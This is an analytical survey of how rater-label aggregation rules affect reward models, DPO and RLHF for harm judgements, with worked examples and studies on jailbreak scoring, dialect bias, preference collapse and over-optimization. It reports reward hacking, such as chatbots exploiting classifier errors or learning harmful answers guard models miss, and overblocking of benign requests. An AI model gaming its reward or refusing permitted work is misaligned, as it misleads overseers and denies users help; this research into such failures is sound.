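Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no algorithm can always recover average value from comparisons. Suppose a refusal is worth 0 to everyone, and an answer is worth 3 to half of raters and −1 to the rest. The answer's average value is 1. If the answer were instead worth 1 to half of raters and −3 to the rest, its average value would be −1. Both cases produce a 50–50 vote, so any method that uses only votes must rank the refusal and the answer the same way in both cases and be wrong in one.

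A reward model trained on pooled judgements ranks replies by their average value if raters' departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply. Ordinary carelessness might produce departures like these. Contested judgements of harm fit the assumption poorly, because people disagree far more about some replies than others.

Average value is not obviously the right goal either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous, and a rule that counts intensity would tend to do this.

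### Risk-averse scoring on jailbreak prompts

The same team tested a reward model that learns a distribution of scores for each reply. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters compared some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The criterion behind each label served as the hidden context. In the original data, reward models could predict the criterion from the prompt, since most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harm. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

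They then scored pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the harmful reply scored higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary helpfulness comparisons in which the reward model gave the higher score to the reply the human chose.

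| Reward model | Criterion behind the labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

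The mean-and-variance model assigns each reply a normal distribution, and the categorical model spreads probability over ten possible scores. Risk-averse scoring uses the 1st percentile instead of the mean. Suppose a harmful but useful reply has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Scoring by the mean ranks the harmful reply higher, but risk-averse scoring ranks the refusal higher, because its 1st percentile is about 0.3, compared with about −1.5 for the harmful reply.

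The fall from 32.1% to 13.4% overstates the benefit, because a standard model trained on the same data was already at 25.1%. Risk-averse scoring also lowered helpfulness accuracy by about two points relative to that model. The improvement is still considerable, given that the method had no information about which criterion lay behind each label. But the disagreement came from two sets of instructions, not from people with different values, and half of it came from GPT-3.5's labels. The team also scored existing replies and did not train a chatbot on the rewards.

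For judgements of harm, risk-averse scoring shares a drawback with the any-flag rule. A low percentile falls whenever some raters object strongly, whether they have noticed a veiled insult or misread a friendly greeting. Risk-averse scoring should therefore reduce underprotection but increase overblocking. Ordinary helpfulness comparisons are unlikely to reveal this overblocking, which would occur on harmless requests that some raters consider dangerous.

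### Direct alignment with heterogeneous preferences

DPO has no separate reward model, but it pools comparisons in the same way. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) divides people into types with different reward functions and takes the average reward across types as the goal. For each reply, the paper divides its probability after DPO by its probability in the starting model. It proves that, in the limit of infinite data, these ratios rank the replies as Borda count does, with vote shares weighted by how often each alternative appears in the training data.

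That weighting lets irrelevant replies affect the result. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups value reply X at 6 and 3, reply Y at 1 and 9, and reply Z at 4 each. Y has the highest average. When X and Y are equally common in the data, DPO ranks Y above X if Z makes up 2% of the data, but X above Y if Z makes up 4%. If Z were a stock refusal, adding a few more refusals to the data would reverse the order of the other two replies. They also estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. For 20% of the questions, some change in how often each option appears would alter the Borda ranking.

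They also prove that nobody can learn the ranking of replies by average reward without information about the raters. This holds when there are at least two replies and two types of people, and the chance of preferring one reply varies continuously with the difference in reward.

The result changes if one rater of every type labels every pair. Assuming the types are equally common and each follows the Bradley-Terry model, a loss that uses only unanimous pairs leads to the optimal model as the data grow. With more than three types, every loss that leads to the optimal model must discard all pairs on which raters disagree. This holds for losses that depend on the prompt and replies only through their probabilities under the trained and starting models, as DPO's does.

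So consensus filtering, which looked poor for single labels, can recover the average reward under these assumptions, because the odds of a unanimous vote for one reply rather than the other equal exp(sum of the types' reward differences). Suppose two types favour an answer over a refusal by 1.5 each, and a third favours the refusal by 4. The sum is −1, so the refusal is better on average. About 55% of individual votes go to the answer, but 73% of unanimous panels choose the refusal. The third type objects so strongly that it rarely votes for the answer, so unanimous votes for the answer are even rarer.

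Only 4.5% of panels in this example are unanimous, so the developer would discard more than 95% of the labels. The method also treats a rater's inconsistency as a sign of a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters can be inconsistent for other reasons, and a careless member of the objecting group would make the group's objection look mild. The advantage also disappears if panels don't guarantee a seat for each type, because randomly chosen panels are unanimous most often when they include nobody from the minority.

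Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-pairs loss with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for direct alignment. They built the training data by resampling the three types' votes on each pair until all three agreed, so the test doesn't measure what is lost when pairs with split votes are discarded. The test is also weak evidence about harm judgements, where user types would be harder to identify than types that differ in the length of text they prefer.

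### Reward models and African American Language

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, in mainstream English and in African American Language. Rule-based software produced the dialect versions. Every model was less accurate in the dialect, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. These tests on finished models don't show why accuracy fell.

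Some of the errors concerned safety, where switching to dialect can lead to either underprotection or needless refusal. When the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, one model correctly scored a refusal above a reply that disclosed a number. It scored the disclosure higher with the dialect versions. Another model, given a question about where to have a sick dog put down, scored a sympathetic answer higher in mainstream English and a flat refusal higher in the dialect.

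All 17 models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English than to the same replies in dialect, even when the prompt was in dialect. Training a chatbot on these rewards would steer conversations towards mainstream English. Dialect speakers may not object to this. In a study the paper cites, speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable and less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

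The software may account for part of the preference. Reviewers gave one of its two components 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and a reward model could mark down awkward text in any dialect. When Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 human-written pairs, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no significant difference. This result makes a general bias against African American Language less likely, though the test is imperfect because most of the texts were tweets, which the models scored without a prompt.

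In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models reasoning problems in standard English and in dialect, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight of the models gave significantly different average scores to the two versions, but the direction depended on the topic. Across all ten models, algorithm problems scored 0.43 higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored 0.08 and 0.14 higher in the dialect. Scores for maths problems did not differ significantly. All the effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The direction also varied between models. Of two related reward models from one developer, the one built on a base version of Llama scored standard English 0.41 higher, and the one built on an instruction-tuned version scored the dialect 0.19 higher.

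These results conflict less than they appear to. Yang changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer fixed, so the scores mostly measure how a user's wording affects the reward for a correct answer. Mire and colleagues found the clearest preference when they changed the dialect of the reply. Reward models could consistently favour replies in mainstream English without consistently penalising users who write in dialect. The topics also differ, since Yang's problems involve reasoning and no judgements about harm or refusal. Yang also found that words exclusive to the dialect scored higher than words exclusive to standard English when each stood alone as an answer, which is evidence against a simple penalty on dialect words.

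Both studies compare finished reward models that differ in training data, size and base model, and neither varies the aggregation rule, so they can't separate the effect of outvoting raters from other causes. Mire and colleagues suggest that part of the accuracy drop comes from how little African American Language the preference datasets contain, which no aggregation rule would fix. To isolate the rule's effect, researchers would need to train two reward models on the same votes, one with majority labels and one with every vote, and compare their scores on matched dialect pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained suitable pairs of models but did not test them on dialect.

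## Whether optimization amplifies the erased judgements

A classifier that misses veiled insults could do more damage as a reward than as a filter. Each miss by a filter affects a single text, but training on the reward might teach a chatbot to write such insults more often. Optimization would then increase the content that the outvoted raters objected to, after the vote had already dropped their judgement.

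Consider content like comment A, the invented remark that 26% of raters flag, most of them from the group it demeans. For training to make it more common, four things must be true:

1. The harm score leaves out the minority's judgement.
2. The model can write such content without also writing text that the classifier penalizes.
3. Another part of the reward, such as helpfulness, favours it.
4. Optimization pressure is strong enough for the difference in reward to change the model's behaviour.

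### What the optimum predicts

The penalty for drifting from the starting model is usually β times the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the replies the trained model writes. Here π₀ is a reply's probability before training and π its probability afterwards. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't raise the average reward minus this penalty. That requires reward − β log(π/π₀) to be the same for every reply, and comparing two replies gives

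odds after training = odds before training × exp(difference in reward / β).

Suppose that before optimization, 5% of a chatbot's replies to a prompt are like comment A, and the rest are neutral replies that 2% of raters would flag. The reward is a helpfulness score minus a harm score, and β is 0.1. If the harm score is the majority's verdict, both kinds of reply score 0 for harm. If replies like comment A score 0.2 points higher on helpfulness, optimization multiplies their odds by exp(2), or about 7.4, and raises their share to 28%.

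When the mean label is the harm score, replies like comment A lose 0.26 points and neutral ones lose 0.02. The 0.2 bonus no longer makes up for the 0.24-point difference, and the share falls to 3.4%.

The table repeats the calculation for other rules and for content like comment B, the friendly greeting with a reclaimed word, which 57% of raters flag. Every share starts at 5%.

| Harm score | Like A, no bonus | Like A, 0.2 bonus | Like B, no bonus |
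|---|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict of the whole pool (0 or 1) | 5% | 28% | 0.0002% |
| Classifier trained on majorities of 5 raters | 1.7% | 11% | 0.01% |
| Classifier trained on majorities of 3 raters | 1.0% | 6.9% | 0.01% |
| Classifier trained on mean labels | 0.5% | 3.4% | 0.02% |
| Classifier trained on the any-flag rule, 3 raters | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.001% |

### When the score leaves out the minority

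Majority voting removes outvoted judgements from each label, but not always from the classifier's score. Some five-rater panels include enough objectors to form a majority, so the classifier scores content like comment A at about 0.11. That small penalty limits its share to 11%. The rise to 28% requires a score of almost exactly 0, which can happen when a developer converts the score to a yes-or-no verdict before using it as a reward. The Qwen team's reward of 1 or 0 worked this way.

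Mean labels don't guarantee protection either. If the developer gives harm half as much weight as helpfulness, the penalty on comment A relative to a neutral reply shrinks to 0.12. The bonus then outweighs the penalty, and the share rises to 10.5%.

The mean label also helps only if the classifier can tell veiled insults from small talk. If it can't, both get about the same harm score and the share rises to 28% under every aggregation rule. This failure may be common, since all five commercial moderation services missed a good deal of implicit hate.

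### Whether the model can write it selectively

The formula multiplies the starting model's odds, so if only 0.1% of its replies are like comment A, the same bonus raises that share to 0.7%.

The formula also assumes that training can adjust each kind of reply separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all its replies, so a penalty on open abuse may also make veiled insults rarer, even though the classifier doesn't label them as harmful.

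Limited flexibility can also have less predictable effects. By the formula, a yes-or-no reward should leave the relative odds of all acceptable outputs unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on eight small synthetic models, using bigram models that choose each token based only on the previous one. In all eight tests, nearly every output became acceptable, but their variety fell towards zero. Another bigram model stayed much closer to the target distribution, but only 43% of its outputs were acceptable.

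If something similar happens in a chatbot, content like comment A could become more common or disappear without any bonus, depending on which acceptable replies the model converges on. The effect may be much weaker in chatbots, because their models are far more flexible than bigram models.

### Whether another part of the reward favours it

The best-developed analysis of this premise concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users even when the users are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, to a first approximation, optimization makes agreement more common if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than other replies. The reward is learned from raters' preferences, so a bias in those preferences can cause the increase.

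As 1/β rises from zero, the share s of replies with any given kind of content changes at an initial rate of s(1 − s) times the gap between their average reward and that of the other replies. For a 5% share and a gap of 0.2, the rate is 0.0095. Extrapolating at that rate to β = 0.1 gives a share of 14.5%, about half the exact figure of 28%, because growth speeds up as the share increases.

In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and caused drift in every configuration they considered. The experiments concern agreement with users, not harm labels, so they make it plausible that veiled insults earn a similar bonus but don't measure whether they do. Such a bonus is likely when a user politely voices a prejudice. If raters outside the targeted group like agreement and don't notice the insult, a reply that agrees with the user scores higher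 on helpfulness and is penalized little for harm.

When optimization pressure is strong, the average reward for a group of replies is a poor guide to how common they become. Suppose that one in ten of the replies like comment A scores 0.5 points above a neutral reply, and the other nine score 0.1 below. Their average is 0.04 below neutral, the same deficit as under the mean label with the 0.2 bonus. With β at 1, the share of all replies like comment A falls slightly, to 4.9%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 44%, because the odds of the high scorers relative to neutral replies grow by a factor of 148. The earlier figure of 3.4% therefore depends on the assumption that every reply like comment A earns the same reward.

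### How strong the pressure is

If all replies of one kind earn the same reward, β determines how far their share moves but not whether it rises or falls. The next table shows the share of content like comment A with the 0.2 bonus, again starting at 5%.

| β | Harm scored by majority verdict | Harm scored by mean label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 3.4% |
| 0.04 | 89% | 1.9% |

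Some developers use even smaller values of β. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, describes 0.04 as a "substantially larger" penalty. Raising β to that level delayed training collapse but led to much lower accuracy, which gives developers a reason to keep the penalty weak.

However, values of β are comparable only when the rewards are on the same scale. That experiment used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores several replies to a prompt and measures each reward in standard deviations from the group's average. If the replies in a group differ only in a small helpfulness bonus, dividing by the standard deviation makes a bonus of 0.02 count as much as one of 0.2. Results from mathematics rewards are also weak evidence of what developers do with safety rewards.

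The Qwen team's experiment gives a rough sense of the optimization pressure in safety training. When the guard model's verdict was the only reward, the odds of a refusal grew about 190-fold. A refusal could earn at most 1 point more than another answer, so under the formula, that much growth requires a β of 0.19 or less. This estimate pools very different prompts and assumes the trained model reached the optimum, but it suggests that a β of 0.1 is not unrealistic.

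### Removal needs fewer premises

Comment A becomes more common only if something else in the reward favours it, whereas the harm penalty alone is enough to make Comment B disappear.

Under the mean label, B scores 0.55 points below a neutral reply. Its odds fall by a factor of exp(5.5), or 245, so it makes up about one reply in 4,650. Under the majority verdict, the gap is a full point, and B makes up about one reply in 420,000. Optimization therefore removes nearly all of B under either rule, even though raters split 57 to 43. The mean label still reflects the 43% minority, but a user would hardly notice the difference between the two rules. To hold its share at 5%, content like B would need a helpfulness bonus of 0.55 under the mean label and 1 under the majority verdict.

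*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty leaves every output with some probability, provided the starting model gave it some. It presents this as protection against mode collapse, in which a model's outputs shrink to a few types. The guarantee is weak for this purpose, since an output with a probability of only 1 in 420,000 would still satisfy it.

The KL penalty also does little to discourage such removals. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on training for reasoning, explains that the usual form of the penalty applies when a model writes things the starting model rarely wrote, but not when it stops writing things the starting model often wrote. The second case does carry a penalty, but a very small one. Removing a kind of reply that made up 5% of the total adds −log(0.95), or 0.051, to the KL divergence. With β at 0.1, that lowers the reward by 0.005 points,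 so even a very small harm penalty can outweigh it.

Removal isn't always a loss. Few people want a chatbot to greet them with a reclaimed slur, though a novelist who asks for dialogue between two gay friends might want the word used as the friends would use it. The same pressure also helps the minority of raters (26%) who object to comment A. Without a bonus, optimizing against the mean label reduces the comment's share from 5% to 0.5%.

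The calculation supports a worry about overblocking more strongly than one about underprotection. Optimization removes content if most raters call it harmful and the model can avoid producing it. Under the mean label, even a sizeable minority of raters can be enough.

### Preference collapse

The mean label records the vote on comment B accurately, yet optimization nearly removes the comment. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) study a related effect in models trained on comparisons, which they call preference collapse. The trained model virtually disregards minority preferences, and they argue that this can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

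Their simplest example has no KL penalty. If 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% the other, an accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher. A chatbot that maximizes this reward gives the first reply every time.

With a KL penalty, the outcome depends on the penalty's weight, β. A Bradley-Terry reward model sets the difference between two replies' rewards to the logarithm of the vote odds, so training multiplies the starting odds by the vote odds raised to the power 1/β. If the two replies are equally likely before training and β is 1, the chatbot produces them in proportion to their votes. If β is 0.1, a 51–49 vote split becomes a 60–40 split in the chatbot's replies, a 57–43 split becomes 94–6, and odds of 2 to 1 become 1,024 to 1.

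*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports a proof that RLHF and DPO amplify majority preferences "by several orders of magnitude". This can happen even when the reward model learns from every vote. If two thirds of people prefer a reply, the odds in its favour are 2 to 1, and optimization that raises those odds to the tenth power makes them 1,024 to 1. Training the reward model on majority labels makes the effect far larger. Majorities of five raters favour the same reply with odds of about 3.8 to 1, which become roughly 570,000 to 1 when raised to the tenth power.

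### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

Xiao and colleagues blame the KL penalty because it carries over the starting model's preferences. Suppose 57% of people prefer reply X to reply Y, but the starting model writes X only 10% of the time. With the penalty's weight, β, set to 1, the trained model writes X 13% of the time, so the starting model affects the result far more than people's preferences do. A reply that the starting model never writes stays at zero however many people prefer it. This bias could protect a minority view as easily as it suppresses one.

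*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward. According to the paper, the KL penalty counteracts the collapse, but developers have to tune it carefully.

The two explanations are compatible because each describes one factor in the same formula. The starting odds capture the model's existing skew, and exp(difference in reward / β) captures the effect of the reward. The reward, and therefore the choice of aggregation rule, matters more when β is small. When β is large, better labels can do little to correct the starting model's skew.

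*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes separating two functions of the KL penalty: keeping the trained model's replies varied, and keeping them close to what the starting model would write. With a separate weight for each, a developer could increase variety without pulling the model back towards its old preferences.

### Evidence that collapse occurs

Xiao and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, with preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. For each prompt, they generated two replies and measured the mismatch between the trained model's relative probability of writing each one and the reward model's preference between them, where 0 means perfect agreement.

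With standard training, the mismatch for Llama fell as the pressure increased, from 2.23 at β = 1 to 1.98 at 0.5 and 1.53 at 0.1. For OPT it stayed between 1.16 and 1.20. The drop for Llama is compatible with pressure causing collapse. The experiments divided the reward by β, so a lower β also made the target preferences more extreme, and a model can match an extreme target more closely while giving the minority's preferred reply less often.

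The measure is also a poor indicator of opinions. Before training, the models' relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, which the researchers suspect is due to reply length. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long reply is usually far less likely than a short one, even when both express the same view.

A 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, cited in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), bears more directly on the loss of minority opinion. It found that language models trained with RLHF and the usual KL penalty can express a limited range of political views. However, the study concerns politics rather than harm, and its finding doesn't separate the effect of the votes from that of the starting model.

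Xiao and colleagues also tried to remedy the mismatch by replacing the KL penalty with a reward for variety. Applying the reward to every possible reply turned much of OPT's output into nonsense, with a perplexity of 2,344 compared with about 7 under standard training. When the reward applied only to text that was reasonably likely under the starting model, the output stayed readable and the mismatch fell by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. However, the replies were generally less varied, as measured by entropy, than those from standard training.

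Matching the votes is a questionable goal for judgements of harm in any case. Suppose 74% of people prefer a joke with a veiled insult and 26% prefer a harmless one. A chatbot that matched these preferences would tell the insulting joke about three times out of four. The people that joke demeans want it gone, so a collapse onto the harmless joke would suit them better than a proportional mix. Preference collapse hurts a minority when it removes replies they value, and helps when it removes replies they find harmful.

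### Five aggregation rules under DPO

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports the most relevant experiment, which varies the aggregation rule and measures what the trained models write. Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five exchanges with a chatbot for toxicity and four other qualities, on a scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. The 1,761 exchanges all began with prompts related to gender. A chatbot without safety training wrote the replies, and was sometimes instructed to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

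Each exchange had 3.1 raters on average. Their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases, though this counts even the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree".

The team combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, using DPO. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of their replies from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change in score from before DPO. The paper doesn't report the size of each training set, so the sizes in the middle column are estimates from the overall totals.

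| Rule | Toxicity labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Consensus filtering | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and six times as much as consensus filtering did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is useful information, and that majority voting and consensus filtering suppress minority perspectives.

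The small amount of data probably explains much of the result for consensus filtering. The supplement defines the preferred reply in each DPO pair as the one that participants rated higher. If both replies needed unanimous ratings, and unanimity on one were independent of unanimity on the other, only about 2% of possible pairs would remain. A model trained on so few examples would change little, regardless of their labels.

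Averaging and majority voting offer a fairer comparison, because both give one label per exchange. The number of labels is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between them (0.229 against 0.158). But the gap doesn't show that averaging preserved a minority view. With about three raters and five possible answers, many exchanges have no most frequent answer, and the team broke ties at random. If three raters choose "disagree", "neutral" and "strongly agree", the "majority" label is one of their ratings picked at random. That would explain why majority voting did barely better than using one rater. Averaging reduces random error in such cases, and would do so even if the raters disagreed only through carelessness.

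Rounding and ties may also affect how many pairs each rule produces, since two replies with the same label give DPO no preferred reply. Without the number of pairs for each rule, readers can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from differences in that number.

### What lower toxicity leaves open

A lower toxicity score doesn't show that the outvoted raters are protected. GPT-4o-mini gave each reply a single score, and two human experts checked 50 replies, with about 85% agreement. The paper doesn't report whether women, for example, found the trained models' replies less demeaning than before. If GPT-4o-mini misses veiled insults, a chatbot could write more of them while its toxicity score falls. The score also doesn't measure overblocking, because a model that avoids harmless discussion of gender would still get a low toxicity score.

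Another part of the study suggests that whose ratings a model is trained on can affect what it writes. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on the same number of men's ratings. This difference was less than half the 0.084 difference between keeping every rating and majority voting, but the comparison is loose because the training sets differed in size.

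In the study, 20.8% of the replies that people rated as emotionally aware were also rated as toxic, so a reward for emotional awareness could favour some toxic replies. On average, though, training on emotional awareness alone lowered toxicity by about 0.146. Training for both qualities together lowered it by 0.159, less than the 0.243 from training on toxicity alone. These averages could still hide growth in a small class of contested replies.

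Ali and colleagues did not vary optimization pressure. They compared DPO with GRPO, but these are different training methods rather than different strengths of one method, and the paper doesn't report the β used for DPO. Xiao and colleagues varied β but not the aggregation rule.

To test the amplification argument directly, researchers could train harm classifiers on the same votes, one with majority labels and one with mean labels, use each as part of a reward at several values of β, and ask members of the targeted groups to rate the replies. If the argument is right, lowering β should make content like comment A more common with majority labels and less common with mean labels. If it becomes rarer with both, the likely reasons are that nothing else in the reward favours it or that the penalty on open abuse also suppresses it.

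## How aggregation interacts with reward hacking

If a chatbot writes more veiled insults after training, the problem may lie in the labels or in the classifier. The classifier may have learned its labels well, but those labels left out the judgments of annotators who recognized the insults. Or the labels may have been adequate, but the chatbot learned wordings that the classifier wrongly scores as harmless.

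Exploiting the classifier's errors is plainly reward hacking. Whether optimizing for an incomplete label also counts depends on what the developer wanted the score to measure. If the score was meant only to predict the majority's verdict, a chatbot that writes more remarks like comment A is doing what the developer wanted. But if the developer wanted to protect the people such remarks demean, the chatbot has raised its score without protecting them.

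The two problems also need different repairs. More training examples could teach the classifier to recognize wordings it misread, but they wouldn't restore a judgement that aggregation erased, because the same rule would label the new examples the same way.

### Asking the original raters

A developer can distinguish classifier errors from aggregation failures by showing the optimized outputs to the original raters, or to new ones recruited in the same way, and recording the votes by group. If the classifier scores an output as harmless but the new votes, combined under the original rule, label it harmful, the classifier is wrong. If the new label is also harmless but most raters from the targeted group flagged the output, the label doesn't reflect that group's votes.

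Here are two invented outputs that the classifier scores as harmless. The targeted group supplies 20% of the raters.

| Output | Members who flag it | Others who flag it | Chance that five new raters vote it harmful | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remark like comment A | 90% | 10% | 11% | The label left the group out |
| Open abuse in an unusual spelling | 90% | 80% | 96% | The chatbot exploited the classifier |

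Every classifier makes some mistakes, and exploitation means that they became more common during training, so the raters should also judge outputs from before training. Accuracy on the original test set won't show the increase. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of errors in automatic answer checkers, cites a case in which a checker caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

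The earlier outputs also let raters object to content that has since disappeared. Raters should also see the requests that the chatbot now refuses and say whether it should have answered. A refusal rarely looks harmful, so asking only about harm would miss overblocking.

The test needs about 430 outputs from before training and 430 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share that a group finds demeaning, even if the group's verdict on each output is free of error. Ali and colleagues, who compared five aggregation rules, knew their raters' gender and could have run a version of this test, but they scored the trained models' replies with GPT-4o-mini.

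### Over-optimization

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines over-optimization as the stage at which the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stops improving and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2022 with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimized against those smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and then declined.

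A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how the decline can come about. A model has three possible replies to a prompt. Two are common, with probabilities of 49% each and acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The remaining one is rare, at 2%, and has an acceptability of only 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability with a spurious feature that favours the rare reply, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The better of the two common replies earns more, and the reward therefore looks sound on ordinary output. Applying the earlier formula for the optimum under a KL penalty gives these results:

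| Penalty weight β | Share of the rare reply | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

At first, training mostly replaces the worse common reply with the better one, and acceptability rises. After that, reward can increase only through the rare reply, and acceptability falls below its starting point.

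Whether anyone notices the decline in quality depends on who judges acceptability. If the rare reply resembles comment A and the developer checks quality with majority labels, the measured quality never falls, though members of the targeted group would see the decline.

The pattern persists in current systems. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a judge to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, both the training judge and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The training judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell by about three points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

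Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain such a divergence, because it would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. They concede that the stronger judge's errors might change as the model changes. Their method detects exploitation of the training judge, but it would probably miss a judgement that aggregation erased if both judges lack it.

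As a simple remedy, they also removed a random part of the criteria from the reward at each step so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. Dropping about half slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The stronger judge's average score late in training was 30.1% instead of 28.2% on medicine, and 57.4% instead of 50.4% on science.

A tight limit on distance from the starting model doesn't always prevent reward hacking. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. Its KL divergence from the starting model was still below 0.01. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger test set had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The paper's title calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", which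 resembles a chatbot's needless refusals.

An inaccurate score doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every output. It still ranks outputs correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring of many outputs does no harm. Errors matter only when they favour some outputs over others.

More preference data delays the decline, but even large increases in data help only modestly. Aouad and colleagues derive a law in which the attainable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence the developer allows or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. If this law held exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit set by the data by only about 40%. Their experiments fit the law well, though the preferences came from a large reward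 model rather than people.

### Qwen3Guard, from labels to refusals

The guard model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how many steps can separate a human judgement from a chatbot's behaviour. The Qwen team assembled 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and some synthetic. After the model votes and the comparison of a stricter and a looser classifier described earlier, the team corrected labels it considered noisy, using another model, Qwen3-32B, as a teacher.

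The controversial class therefore doesn't necessarily match human disagreement. If people were evenly split on an example but both classifiers labeled it safe, it would count as safe. The team also describes the two classifiers inconsistently. It reports that extra safe examples made a classifier more permissive, but it also says the stricter classifier was the one trained on extra safe examples. One of these statements is probably a mistake.

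When the guard's verdict was the only reward, controversial answers received no reward. This amounts to an any-flag rule over the two classifiers, because an answer fails if either classifier would flag it. The refusal rate rose to 96.6% without a reasoning stage, and from 6.5% to 95.2% with one.

The earlier estimate that the model refused at least 135 of the 210 benign prompts assumes the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole test set. The team doesn't report refusals of harmful and benign prompts separately. If the rate covers only the harmful prompts, it doesn't measure overblocking.

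The training prompts are a simpler explanation than the controversial class. All of them were harmful, and the team kept only those that the starting model answered with both safe and unsafe replies across samples. The model never lost reward for refusing a harmless request because training included none.

The team's hybrid reward starts from a helpfulness score, then caps unsafe answers at −10 and refusals at −5. It brought refusals down to 5.3% without a reasoning stage, and WildGuard, a guard model from another developer, judged 98.1% of the resulting answers safe. The model must have responded without refusing to at least about 1,880 of the 2,000 harmful prompts, whichever prompts the refusal rate covers. The high safety rate therefore depends on how well the judges assess those responses.

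After training, Qwen3-235B, a large general model, rated 13.5% of the chatbot's answers unsafe, while WildGuard rated 1.9% unsafe. If both judged the same answers, WildGuard passed at least 86% of those that Qwen3-235B rated unsafe. Before training, this minimum was 33%. The chatbot may have learned to write harmful answers that guard models tend to miss, or training may have removed the obvious cases first and left the ones on which judges differ. The team didn't collect human ratings, which could settle the question.

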